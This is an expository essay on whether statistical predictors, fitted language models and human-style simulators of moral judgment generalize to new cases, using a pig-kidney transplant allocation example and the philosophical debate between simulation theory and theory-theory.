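# Whether outside predictors of human judgment generalize to novel and counterfactual situations

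## What are outside predictors and simulators of human judgment?

Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science build models of human judgment, which predict what people will choose, approve or condemn in a situation described to them. Some of these models use an equation or patterns in past data. Others try to reach the answer the way a person would. How well either kind works in situations that nobody has yet put to people is an open question, and a hospital might want to know this for kidney transplants.

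About 90,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney. The news article *In a first, a pig kidney kept a patient alive* (Rabin, 2026) describes Tim Andrews, who lived for nine months with a kidney from a genetically modified pig and later became the first known patient to receive a human kidney after a pig kidney. Doctors hope pig kidneys can spare patients dialysis (the regular filtering of the blood by a machine) while they move up the waiting list. Suppose one human kidney becomes available and two patients match it. Anna has waited seven years, has no children, and has lived on a working pig kidney for the past year. Ben has waited three years, has two young children, and depends on dialysis. The hospital wants to know whom the public would choose, but no survey has covered this choice.

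### Forecasting from the outside

The hospital does have answers to simpler questions. Participants in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) had to choose which of two patients should receive a single kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked twenty members of the American public about similar pairs and described the patients by six features, including years on the waiting list, dependents, and the years of life a transplant would add.

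An outside predictor takes a description of a situation and forecasts how people will respond, without running a human-like process. For example, it might predict the share of people who will choose Anna from the features of Anna and Ben.

One way to build such a predictor is to write down a behavioral theory, an explicit equation or procedure said to describe how people choose. The best-known example is prospect theory, which deals with gambles and holds, among other things, that losses weigh more heavily on people than equal gains. For kidneys a simple theory might hold that people award points: 0.3 for each year of waiting and 0.5 for each dependent (both numbers are invented for illustration). Anna then scores 2.1 and Ben 1.9. A standard formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

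$$P(\text{Anna}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.1 - 1.9)}} \approx 0.55$$

Equal scores would give 50%, and a very large gap would give near certainty. The forecast for Anna is 55%, and it would be the same without the pig kidney, because the equation has no term for pig kidneys.

A theory-free predictor is an outside predictor that learns from data alone, with no assumptions taken from psychology or economics. Its builders give past cases and answers to a general machine-learning method, which searches for patterns that link them. Engineers may well find this approach tempting, according to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021). Its advantage is that it can learn patterns no one has proposed. Half of the interviewees in the study by Keswani and colleagues, for instance, did not treat features as the points equation does. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents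 but not how many, and a flexible method can learn that kind of step from the data. However, human answers are noisy, and Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues argued in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) that off-the-shelf methods need massive samples to capture them.

Hybrid models are machine-learning models that take the ideas or forecasts of a behavioral theory as inputs, which is meant to let them learn from less data. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes one for choices between lotteries. The model's inputs include 13 features based on six mechanisms from a theory called BEAST, along with BEAST's own forecast. The learning method works out from the data how much to rely on each input. Bourgin and colleagues took a related approach, using behavioral theories to generate artificial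 choices and training neural networks (programs with very many adjustable numbers) on them, so that the networks had already learned something before they were given real choices.

### Fitting, held-out tests and distribution shift

Each of these models has parameters, which are numbers that its builders can adjust. In the kidney equation they are the 0.3 and the 0.5. Fitting a model, or training it, means adjusting the parameters until the forecasts come close to people's answers. If the equation forecasts 55% for a patient and 70% of respondents choose her, its error is 15 percentage points. Researchers commonly square these errors, so that one large error counts for more than several small ones, and average them over all the cases. A computer then looks for the parameters that make the average smallest.

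A small average error on the cases used to fit a model proves little, since a flexible model can in effect memorize those cases, including their noise. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, in which they set aside some data from the same source, fit the model to the rest, and score its predictions on the data they set aside. Plonsky and colleagues ran a public competition with such a test. Entrants developed their models on 210 choice problems and had to predict behavior in 60 others, which the organizers published only after the deadline. All 270 problems came from the same space of possible problems, so the new ones differed from the old ones only in the ways the old ones already varied.

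In real forecasts, the cases a model must predict often differ from the cases researchers used to fit it. This difference is called distribution shift, and it comes in degrees. Prediction becomes extrapolation when the new conditions are outside the range used in fitting or are of a different kind. If nobody in the survey was older than 75, an 85-year-old patient is a mild example, because the model already has age as an input. Anna's pig kidney is a more extreme example because it is a new kind of condition.

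The shift can also be hard to notice because it involves a familiar feature. Most people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought time on the waiting list was important, but for different reasons. Some saw it as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how long the patient had endured the disease and its treatment, and some thought it fair to put those who had waited longest first. For patients on dialysis, these reasons mostly lead to the same judgment, so a single weight, such as 0.3 per year of waiting, can stand in for all of them without recording which reason produced it. For Anna, they lead to different judgments. Her seven years of waiting still count in full for anyone who cares about fairness, but her need is less urgent because the pig kidney works.

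### Simulators and the dispute about mindreading

A simulator forecasts a person's response by running the same kind of process on the same situation. The most familiar simulator is another person. Suppose a hospital asks a nurse to guess how the public would choose between Anna and Ben. She could look up old survey results, or she could imagine making the decision herself and use her own choice as the forecast.

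The contrast between these two methods comes from a dispute in the philosophy of mind over how people understand one another, an ability that philosophers call mindreading or folk psychology. Theory-theory holds that people do this using a mostly tacit body of knowledge about minds, much as scientists use a theory to reason about things they cannot see. One of its principles might be that if a person wants something and believes a certain action will secure it, they will, other things being equal, decide on that action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), some defenders of the theory regard the core of this knowledge as innate, while others think children build it up from evidence, as scientists do.

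Simulation theory took its modern form in 1986, in papers by the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal. On this view, people use their own minds as a model of other people's. To predict an opponent's move, a chess player imagines having her goals and beliefs, decides what he would do, and expects her to do the same. His decision-making runs "off-line", meaning that it produces an imagined decision but no action. He needs no general knowledge of what makes people tick because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) puts it, "we just do the ticking for them". Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared this to predicting how an airplane will behave by building a model and trying it, rather than by working from the specifications and aerodynamic theory. To predict people, we don't have to build a model because we can use our own minds.

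Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a form of theorizing. When someone imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, his knowledge of physics determines what he imagines, and Dennett saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should differ. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that people resemble each other and do not resemble bridges. A system can run its own process in place of another's if the two are alike in the relevant respects; otherwise it needs a theory. This is a good reply, but it makes simulation depend on that likeness, and this dependence matters a great deal when the simulator is a machine.

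Many philosophers have since settled on the view that we predict other people through a mixture of simulation and knowledge about people. Heal herself limited simulation to thinking in which one thought leads to another for reasons, and held that the rest requires knowledge. For example, nobody works out how a drug will affect a friend's mood by imagining the friend's beliefs. Similarly, the nurse can think through the reasons for preferring Ben, but if tired respondents tend to pick whichever patient is listed first, she needs to know about that tendency to predict it.

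### Why fitted language models are hard to place

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Researchers can ask one how people would answer a question, or they can fit it further to records of human responses. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by fitting an existing model, Llama 3.1, to over 10 million choices from more than 160 psychological experiments. *Centaur* (2024) presents it as a foundation model of human cognition. The hospital could describe Anna and Ben to such a model in ordinary sentences, including the pig kidney, which it cannot do with the points equation.

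Centaur looks like an outside predictor because it turns a description into a forecast, and its makers fitted it to people's choices without any record of how people arrived at them. But it began as a model of text, much of which consists of people giving reasons and arguing, so it may have learned something like that reasoning too. Its answers cannot settle whether it did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that two systems can perform the same function by entirely different mechanisms, and that comparing their outputs would not distinguish them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and places Centaur on a path towards a model of behavior "sans cognition".

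Philosophers had already raised this problem with an invented character called Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner. Most people picture a yellow banana by reusing their visual system, but Rosanna produces the same picture by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of how vision works. Susan Hurley proposed that simulation means reusing the mechanism that produces the original state. By that definition, Rosanna is not simulating, however good her picture. A strict reading of Hurley's condition also rules out every machine, since no machine has a human brain to reuse. Heal preferred a more abstract definition that doesn't specify the underlying mechanism. It allows for a machine that goes through the same kind of steps on different hardware, and it fits the definition of a simulator given above.

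A model's wrong answers are better evidence than its right ones of how it reaches its judgments. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, includes a game in which players see a few numbers and judge whether another number is likely to belong with them. Given 15, 39 and 35, two of eleven people thought 41 was likely. Every run of every language model answered yes, reasoning that all the numbers were odd. The people seem to have hedged between that rule and a looser sense that the numbers were in the teens and thirties. The sample was small, the researchers picked the example because the mismatch was severe, and the models were general-purpose, not fitted to human choices as Centaur is. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) examines whether such fitting makes a model's process more like people's, or only its answers. Until there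 is evidence about the process, the cautious course is to count a fitted language model as an outside predictor.

### Four demands on a forecaster

The hospital's problem gets harder the further its question lies from the answers it already has. The easiest task is to predict judgments about new cases of a familiar kind. If Anna were back on dialysis, she and Ben would be one more pair described by waiting time and dependents, in a combination nobody has judged. Held-out tests measure how well a predictor handles such cases. Even here, no predictor can be perfect, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. Keswani and colleagues showed all 20 of their interviewees two pairs from an earlier study, in which many participants had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. Fourteen interviewees chose patient A in one pair, and 12 did in the other. *Who Gets the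 Kidney?* (2025), which puts such dilemmas to language models, describes human hesitation over them as pervasive.

With the pig kidney restored, the hospital faces a new kind of case, because the description includes something that no earlier case varied. Cases can be new in this way to different degrees. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments with a changed cover story, then on a changed task structure, then on domains absent from its training data, including moral decisions. An earlier study, *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023), fitted a model to two tasks and tested it on a third, which it rightly calls a much stronger test than a held-out sample of the same tasks. Psychologists have a formal version called the generalization criterion, in which they fit models on one experimental design and compare their forecasts on a different design without changing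 the parameters. For Anna and Ben the check is easy, since the hospital only needs to run the survey.

A survey cannot collect a counterfactual judgment, the judgment a person would make in circumstances that have not occurred. Anna and Ben are invented, but a respondent's verdict on them would be an actual judgment, made today. Suppose instead that pig kidneys lasted fifteen years and every hospital had them in stock. Would people who had grown used to that still give a patient with a working pig kidney a place in the queue for a human one? A survey can ask today's public to imagine such a world, but their answers would be today's opinions about it, which amount to forecasts of what they would think if they lived in it.

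A reflective judgment, the one a person would reach with more information, time and careful thought, is the hardest kind to pin down. Information alone can matter a good deal. Researchers once feared that a pig kidney might make a patient more likely to reject a human one later, and a respondent with the same worry might pass Anna over. According to the head of the company that breeds the pigs, who has an obvious interest, the experience of two patients suggests that the fear was unfounded. Time and thought also matter. Four of the twenty interviewees changed their opinions during a single conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. A model fitted to first answers will reproduce those answers, and more faithfully as the fit improves. This is a problem for value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value from their behavior or judgments, if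 the aim is to learn the values people would hold after thinking. No data set contains the final answers, because nobody can say when the thinking is done, and another hour of talk might have changed the minds of more interviewees or returned some of the four to their original opinions.

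## Why might a simulator generalize where an outside predictor fails?

For the cases that trouble the hospital most, it has no past answers to fit a model to. The attraction of a simulator is that it might do without them. The argument runs as follows:

1. An outside predictor learns a regularity from past cases, such as a tendency to favor patients who have waited longer.
2. The regularity holds only while the conditions behind it hold. Long waits used to mean long years on dialysis, until pig kidneys separated the two.
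3. The process by which people reach a judgment stays the same. A respondent considers Anna with the same mind she used for earlier patients.
4. A simulator runs that process on the new case, so its forecast should change wherever people's judgments change.
5. A simulator therefore needs no record of how people judged cases of the new kind.

The Lucas critique in economics is a version of step 2, applied to forecasts of how people will respond to a new policy. The other steps come from the philosophers who proposed simulation theory, although none of them set the argument out in quite this form. They were comparing simulation with a theory that people hold in their heads, not with a statistical model.

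In one example from Gordon's 1986 paper, *Folk Psychology as Simulation*, a man wonders what he would do if he believed there was a burglar in the basement. This has not happened, but he can suppose that there is a burglar and see what he decides, without any record of past burglaries. Heal's essay of the same year, *Replication and Functionalism*, contrasts a functional strategy, which treats mental states as items with typical causes and effects, with a replicative strategy, which recreates the other person's thinking. She argues that people use the second.

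In *Interpretation Psychologized* (1989), Alvin Goldman allowed that in familiar cases people often predict each other from "inductively acquired information", meaning stored generalizations, but he held that these derive from earlier simulations. If he is right, a person falls back on simulation when a case is too strange for her generalizations to cover.

Stich and Nichols (1992), who opposed simulation theory, pointed out in *Folk Psychology* that a forecaster who uses a simulation need not know the principles that govern human decision-making. If human decision-making has a quirk that nobody has noticed, the simulator has it too and will reproduce it. By contrast, a forecaster who relies on a theory makes mistakes wherever the theory has gaps.

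The psychologist Paul Harris gave an example in which this seems to work. An English speaker who is asked to predict which sentences other English speakers will call ungrammatical will get nearly all of them right, including sentences she has never seen. She reads each one, notices whether it sounds wrong to her, and assumes that others will agree. It seems unlikely that she has a second, matching grammar just for predicting other people's judgments. Stich and Nichols (1995) accepted this account of the grammar case in *Second Thoughts on Simulation* and expected it to apply to many others. The case is a good precedent for the nurse, who also has to predict a judgment and can start by making one herself.

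### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of a regularity that fails. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared forecasts made by formula with those made by experienced clinicians, and asked what a clinician might know that a formula leaves out. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then abandon the formula's forecast. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl explained that the formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that a sample of several hundred people may not contain one.

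The example supports the first two steps of the argument but gives much less support to the last three, because a forecaster can deal with the broken leg without simulating anyone. Meehl's own explanation was that a broken leg is one of a class of injuries that keep people from moving about, which going to the movies requires. The formula failed because it was too narrow to include this general knowledge about bodies, but a broader outside predictor could include it.

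Meehl also warned against relying on the example. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies his book reviewed, the formulas did as well as the clinicians or better, although the clinicians were free to look for exceptions like the broken leg. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who may overrule a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

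As an invented example, suppose a formula makes 1,000 forecasts and gets 20 wrong, all because of real broken-leg exceptions. A judge spots 15 of the 20, but she also wrongly sees an exception in 5% of the other 980 cases. She corrects 15 errors and introduces 49 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to 54. When real exceptions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can outweigh the gains.

It is unclear whether Anna's pig kidney is like a broken leg, which is easy to verify and almost settles whether someone goes out. The pig kidney is just as easy to verify, but its effect on the public's judgment is a guess. The nurse may think it obviously puts Ben first, while most respondents go on counting years.

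### What a simulator has to get right

Step 4 assumes that the simulator is working on the same situation as the person it simulates. Stich and Nichols doubted that people manage this, and cited experiments in which most observers mispredict what participants do. In one, experimenters tell participants that they are unusually good at some task and later reveal that the test was bogus, but many participants still believe they are good at it. Students who hear about the experiment usually predict that the belief will disappear. If the students were running their own minds on the participants' situation, they should have predicted the result even without knowing about this tendency.

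Harris replied that the students had the wrong inputs. A participant believes the result for a time before learning that it was false, whereas a student hears about the result and its retraction in a single story and never believes it. Stich and Nichols thought this was a fair challenge, since researchers can test it by presenting the two pieces of information separately. But they pointed out that imagined inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so a defender of simulation can explain away any failure unless he says in advance which features have to match. He would also have to explain why everyday predictions based on such imperfect inputs are usually right. According to *Rethinking Co-cognition*, a later reply to Heal by the same two critics, she came to agree that simulation theorists owe some account of the failures. Whatever the tests show about people's accuracy, the argument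 has a weakness in step 5. The nurse can't simulate a respondent's view of Anna without knowing what respondents believe about pig kidneys, for instance whether they fear that one will make a later human kidney fail. She can't find that out by imagining, so a simulator may well need data on what people believe about a new case, even though it needs none on how they judged it.

Step 3 assumes that the simulator and the person share the relevant process. In the grammar example they do, because both speak English. Judgments about who should get a kidney vary more. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed valued time on the waiting list for different reasons. The hospital wants to know what share of the public would choose Anna, but the nurse's own reaction gives only one verdict. To forecast a percentage, the nurse would have to simulate several kinds of respondent and know how common each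 kind is.

Building a simulator also requires a theory of which features matter, and that theory can be wrong about new cases for the same reasons as any other. Stich and Nichols noted that even an engineer with a wind tunnel needs some theory to decide which properties of the airplane the model should have. The model needs the right wing shape, for example, but not the same paint color. The designer of a machine meant to reason about kidneys as people do must likewise decide which features of human thought to copy, and a feature that made no difference in the old cases may matter in the new one.

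A simulator must also keep its own beliefs separate from those of the person it simulates. Stich and Nichols illustrated this with Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just met an Italian called Maria. Someone predicting what Sven will say about Maria can adopt his premise and infer that Maria likes pasta. But the predictor must treat that conclusion as Sven's belief, not her own, and set aside whatever she knows about Italians who dislike pasta. Goldman, in *Simulating Minds* (2006), called this separation "quarantine" and regarded its failures as the source of many mistakes in which people attribute their own knowledge or tastes to others.

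A simulator's failures may be hard to avoid. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) proposes that the brain starts by assuming a single shared world, without marking facts as "mine" or "yours", and makes a correction only when another person's behavior doesn't fit. He compares this to video compression, which stores only how each frame differs from the one before. The scheme is efficient because most people agree on most facts. But in a situation nobody has been in yet, there is no behavior to reveal a mismatch, so these corrections can't happen. The simulator's own view then becomes the forecast by default. This is most likely to go wrong where the simulator differs from the public, as a transplant nurse does in knowing far more than most people about kidneys.

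Philosophers disagree about how much complexity all this adds to simulation. A person's own decision-making system in effect serves as a database on how people decide, so she doesn't need a separate one. But Stich and Nichols observed that she also needs a mechanism to take the system off-line, give it pretended inputs and read its output as a prediction, and they expected this to be hard to get right. Goldman answered that people have such a mechanism anyway. A driver whose friends have not chosen a restaurant can work out the best route to each candidate as though the choice had been made. Stich and Nichols replied that the driver might simply be solving a problem about roads, without pretending anything. Neither side had a working model, so simplicity does not settle the dispute.

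### Could a good enough theory do as well?

Stich and Nichols had a more general objection. They examined each argument for simulation and found that the evidence fitted a tacit theory equally well. By "theory" they meant any stored body of information about how people behave, including what a neural network stores in its connection strengths. On this definition, even a theory-free predictor has a theory once its builders have fitted it. A predictor therefore need not share a process with people to make correct predictions, because a theory that captures how the process responds to every change will produce the same forecasts. Goldman had accepted in 1989 that a good theory can generate a sequence of steps that runs parallel to the events it describes.

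Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, took the point further before answering it. She imagined a person who could disconnect her heart, or carry a spare one, and use it to predict what other people's hearts will do. Told that a man has climbed three flights of stairs, this person puts the spare heart through the equivalent and reports that his pulse has risen to 120. The heart's size, layout and muscle strength each affect her predictions just as a separate statement in a cardiology textbook would. If having a tacit theory only means having something inside that plays this role, she has a tacit theory of hearts. Heal noted that it is an unusually good one, because it can't be false so long as hearts are alike, and its owner can't forget part of it. The heart would also respond to conditions that no textbook mentions, which is what the hospital wants from a simulator.

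Heal concluded that the dispute was in danger of disappearing if it concerned only the machinery inside the head, so she shifted it to how people think about the content of others' thoughts. She argued that thinking about another person's thoughts extends the ability to think about their subject matter. People may know general truths, such as that beliefs and desires lead to actions. But to predict what someone with particular beliefs and desires will conclude, they have to consider the content of those beliefs themselves and work out where it leads. Heal doubted that any theory people could know would deliver predictions this specific. Such a theory would need rules for which background facts matter in each case and for what to do when other things are not equal, problems that researchers on reasoning and artificial intelligence had not solved. One of these is the frame problem, the difficulty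 of stating in advance which of the things a thinker knows bear on the question at hand.

Heal doubted that people could know a general theory of which facts are relevant to a judgment. Her doubt is the best reason to expect simulators to have an advantage with new cases, where a previously irrelevant fact may suddenly matter. But she did not claim to have proved that no such theory exists. Gordon's argument from economy has a similar limit. He asks why a brain would use its resources to model systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. A computer has no human mind to use that way, and its owners may be willing to pay for millions of recorded choices. An outside predictor with a good enough theory could therefore match a simulator in principle, but it is still unclear how much that theory must contain.

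### A theorem about adapting to change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent whose regret stays small across a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of them. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected payoff, which depends on its decision and its surroundings, and the best available. A causal model states which variables affect which others and with what probabilities, so it gives the effect of changing one of them. If the agent has zero regret across these changes, the model is exact.

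The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's decisions. Here is a simplified version. A forecaster bets on whether a respondent will choose Anna and gets one point for being right. Let p be the probability that the respondent chooses her, which the observer does not know. The observer changes the setting so that with probability q the respondent's answer stands, and otherwise a machine replaces it with "Ben". The chance that the final answer is Anna is then q times p. A perfect forecaster who knows q bets on Anna when this product is above one half and on Ben when it is below. The observer varies q until the bet switches. If that happens at q = 2/3, then

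$$q \times p = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{2 \times 2/3} = 0.75$$

The observer puts Anna on dialysis and finds a switch at 2/3, then takes her off it, changing nothing else, and finds a switch at 5/6. These correspond to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.60, so the observer can infer from the forecaster's bets that dialysis affects the choice, and by how much. Repeating this for other variables recovers the rest of the model. If the forecaster is imperfect, the recovered probabilities are slightly off, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links. When the regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it.

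The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent's decision must not alter the variables that determine its payoff, which is true of a private forecast but not of one that the hospital publishes and the public reacts to. There must be no single decision that is best under all the changes. The agent must know what has changed or be able to adapt to it. The theorem also assumes a very wide range of changes, covering interventions on each relevant variable and random mixtures of those interventions. The result holds for "almost all" environments, excluding special cases in which the probabilities cancel exactly.

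For predictors of people, this supports the first half of the argument for simulators. A forecaster that has learned only which features went together in old surveys cannot stay accurate under every change to the causes of human judgment. But this doesn't show that the forecaster must work like a person. A causal model could include the effect of dialysis on perceived urgency, and of urgency on the chance of being chosen, without any of the thoughts or feelings that produce these effects in a respondent. How detailed the model must be depends on the changes under which it must stay accurate. If only the patients' descriptions vary, it needs only the effect of descriptions on choices, but if respondents' beliefs vary too, it must also represent the effect of those beliefs.

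The theorem also doesn't show how a forecaster could acquire such a model. It describes agents that already succeed, and survey data from familiar cases may be compatible with several causal models that make different predictions about Anna. It also takes the list of variables as given. If a pig kidney isn't on the list, the theorem covers it only if it acts through a variable that is, such as urgency, much as Meehl's forecaster handled a broken leg by recognizing it as an immobilizing injury.

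A simulator would pass the same test. The observer could vary the inputs to Heal's spare heart and recover a causal model of hearts from the resulting changes in the predictions, although nobody wrote one down. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a simulator from a good theory. Either would count as having learned the model if it correctly predicted the effects of every such change.

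## How well do people predict others in unfamiliar situations by simulating them?

So far the case for simulators has rested mostly on argument. The only simulators researchers can test today are people predicting other people, and psychologists have tested them for decades. The results are hard to interpret because someone who predicts correctly may be simulating or may be applying what she knows about people. Mistakes are more informative, because only a simulator should reproduce human quirks that nobody has told her about.

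### The price of a lottery ticket

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported a quirk of this kind. She sold $1 tickets for a football pool in an insurance office, letting some buyers choose their ticket and giving others no choice. She then asked how much they would sell it back for. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others asked for $1.96, although choosing a ticket does not change its chance of winning.

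Stich and Nichols read an account of the experiment to undergraduates, who expected no real difference between the two groups. Harris and Goldman objected that the students had heard about both conditions within a minute or two, whereas each buyer knew only one and had owned the ticket for days. Stich and Nichols accepted this and ran a better test, which they and their colleagues describe in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. Thirty participants judged whether 15 sentences were grammatical and received a ticket for a $30 lottery as a reward. Half picked one of three tickets and half had no choice. About five minutes later, the experimenter asked what price they would sell it for. Another 77 people watched a videotape of a man going through the procedure, either choosing his ticket or being given one, and predicted the price he would ask.

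| Average price | Chose the ticket | Had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own price | $6.29 | $1.60 |
| Observers' forecast | $7.82 | $9.37 |
| Observers' forecast, leaving out answers above $15 | $4.62 | $3.47 |

The gap between the two groups of participants was statistically significant, but neither gap in the observers' forecasts was. Nichols and colleagues argued that if people predict others by simulating them, a forecast can fail only when the predictor's mind works differently from the other person's or she has given it the wrong pretended beliefs and desires. The observers came from the same population as the participants and had seen everything on tape. When the researchers interviewed a number of them afterwards, all remembered correctly whether the man had chosen his ticket. The researchers wrote that they "haven't a clue" what an explanation in terms of simulation might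 be. The failure is easy to explain if people instead predict others using a theory of how people behave, since everyday knowledge about people includes nothing about Langer's effect.

The same observers also predicted the man's verdicts on the 15 sentences, and 84% of their predictions matched the researchers' own verdicts, which were used as the correct answers. Stich and Nichols had accepted that people simulate in the grammar case, but they held that this kind of simulation predicts what people believe, not what they decide to do. A verdict on Anna and Ben is probably closer to a verdict on a sentence than to a selling price.

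Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and their colleagues then tried to reproduce the price difference under the conditions Nichols and colleagues had used, but failed in four experiments. In *Choice or No Choice* (1995), they concluded that the effect depends on some unknown combination of factors, which makes it a poor measure of the accuracy of simulation.

Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that their argument did not need the effect to be easy to reproduce. They noted that the new participants were presumably Austrian and the earlier ones American, which might matter. They also argued that their own participants had shown the effect, so people watching the tape should have foreseen it, whatever its cause. This reply works only if something on the tape caused the effect. With 15 people in each group, part of the difference may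 have been chance, and four failed attempts to reproduce it make that more likely. No forecaster can foresee a chance difference, whether she simulates or not. The observers' forecasts are also weaker evidence against simulation than they first appear, because they leaned in the right direction, by $1.15, once the researchers left out the extreme answers.

The reply included stronger evidence from an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler on the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Students in a university class examined a mug with the school's logo. About half of them, chosen at random, imagined owning it and said which sums they would accept for it. Then everyone received a mug and made the same choices for real money. In one group, the students who made predictions predicted an average price of $3.73 but then asked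 for $5.40, while classmates who had made no prediction asked for $6.46.

These students were predicting themselves, so the predictor and the person being predicted had the same mind. A defender of simulation can still say that imagining ownership is not the same as owning. But someone who cannot imagine what it is like to own a mug in front of her is unlikely to do better at imagining a world in which every hospital has pig kidneys in stock.

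### Telling simulation from theory when the forecast is right

Wrong predictions can only suggest that people were not simulating. In 1999 Perner and colleagues published a method that also works on correct predictions. Some observers see both versions of an experiment side by side, and others see only one version, as the original participants did. Seeing both should help observers who rely on a theory, because the contrast draws attention to the factor that makes the difference. It should not help observers who simulate, and may well hinder them, because their situation is then less like that of the participants.

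The researchers applied the method to estimates of quantities such as the area of Brazil. In two experiments, the original participants had answered on response scales of different lengths, which biased their estimates. Observers predicted this bias more strongly when they saw both scales together, which suggests that they were using a theory. In the third experiment, some participants had made free estimates, which tended to be far from the truth, and others had used a suitable scale, which made their estimates much more realistic. Observers predicted the difference between the groups more strongly when they saw only one version, which suggests that they were simulating.

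Suppose the hospital wants to know how its staff arrive at their forecasts about Anna. It could ask one group what share of the public would choose her with a pig kidney, a second group the same question without it, and a third group both questions. If the third group says 45% and 70%, while the separate groups say 60% and 65%, the staff are probably applying a belief about what pig kidneys ought to do to people's opinions. If the separate groups differ more, they are probably simulating. (The percentages are invented.)

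This inference could be wrong. Someone who sees both versions might simulate each more carefully, or might think people should be consistent and so understate a difference that her theory predicts. The method also compares groups of observers, so it cannot show which process any one person used. Still, it produced evidence of both processes within a single kind of task, which counts against the view that people use only one.

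### Forecasts of obedience

Forecasts of the results of Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment were famously wrong. Participants believed they were giving a learner an electric shock for each mistake, and the experimenter told them to continue as the shocks grew stronger. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) went on to the strongest shock. Milgram had described the set-up in detail to 14 Yale psychology majors and asked how many of 100 people would go that far. Their answers ranged from none to three.

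*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (Short and Riggs, 2016) traces this failure to a difference in emotional state. The Yale students were calm and had time to reflect, with no authority figure insisting that they carry on. Many participants were in distress. Fourteen broke into nervous laughter, and three had uncontrollable seizures. Short and Riggs suggest that the pressure triggered a bias towards conforming, which the students' simulations left out because nothing triggered it in them. Other psychology students watched the sessions from hiding, knew that the shocks were fake, and still expressed disbelief at how far people went. Their disbelief fits this account, because they felt no pressure either.

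The explanation is plausible, but it implies that a person can have a full description of a situation, and even watch it unfold, without being able to recreate the part that determines what people do. It also offers no remedy except experiencing the real situation. A theory of how people behave is easier to correct, since reading about a finding can be enough. Anyone who has read about Milgram's experiment will now predict far more than 3% obedience because she knows the result, not because she has become better at imagining the situation.

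How much this matters to the hospital depends on what it wants to forecast. A nurse who imagines filling in a survey is in much the same calm state as someone filling one in, but she may do worse at forecasting what a committee would decide while Ben's children wait outside the door.

### The argument from error

Milgram's forecasters were all wrong in the same direction, and the cognitive scientist Rebecca Saxe based a general argument on such errors. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) starts with an inner tube coming off a spiral waterslide. Many people expect the tube to keep curving through the air, and almost nobody expects it to curve the opposite way. This systematic error comes from a mistaken theory of motion. Someone using a scale model of the slide might place the tube carelessly, but her errors would be scattered evenly around the right answer. Saxe concluded that because people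 make systematic errors about each other's minds, they must be using a theory of minds.

The usual defense, which Harris gave, is that the simulation ran on the wrong inputs. Saxe agreed that this accounts for one large class of errors, in which people assume others know what only they themselves know. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* uses a broader term, egocentric bias, for any forecast that stays too close to the predictor's own perspective.

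A well-known example comes from students whom researchers asked to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". As Short and Riggs report it, those who agreed thought that 60% of their fellow students would do the same, while those who refused put the figure at 27%. Short and Riggs regard this as strong evidence for simulation, since the error consists in thinking that others are more like oneself than they are. But a theory that says "most people think as I do" would produce the same figures. Some of the gap may not be an error at all. Suppose a student knows nothing about her fellow students and considers every possible share of agreement equally likely. Her own choice is then a sample of one, and the standard estimate after observing it is

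$$\frac{1+1}{1+2} \approx 67\% \text{ if she agrees}, \qquad \frac{0+1}{1+2} \approx 33\% \text{ if she refuses}$$

These figures are close to what the students said. A person who uses herself as evidence about others can be reasoning sensibly without simulating anyone.

These errors all pull the forecast towards the predictor's own view or state of mind. Saxe's best examples do not, so the wrong-inputs defense does not easily explain them. In one experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman, a four-year-old and an onlooker see someone move a bead, hidden from view, from a dish of red and green beads into a bag. The child knows that the bead is green, but the onlooker doesn't. Asked what color the onlooker thinks it is, most children say red. A child who simulated the onlooker well would say that he doesn't know, and one whose own knowledge biased the simulation would say green. Saxe's explanation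 is that children of this age hold a false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

Short and Riggs suggest instead that, to think as the onlooker does, the child must block out the fact that the bead is green. If the block also stops her from answering "green", only red is left. This would explain the error without assuming that she follows a false rule. It also implies that children stop making the error as their mental control improves, whereas on Saxe's account they stop when they give up the rule. The bead experiment alone is not enough to tell which account is right.

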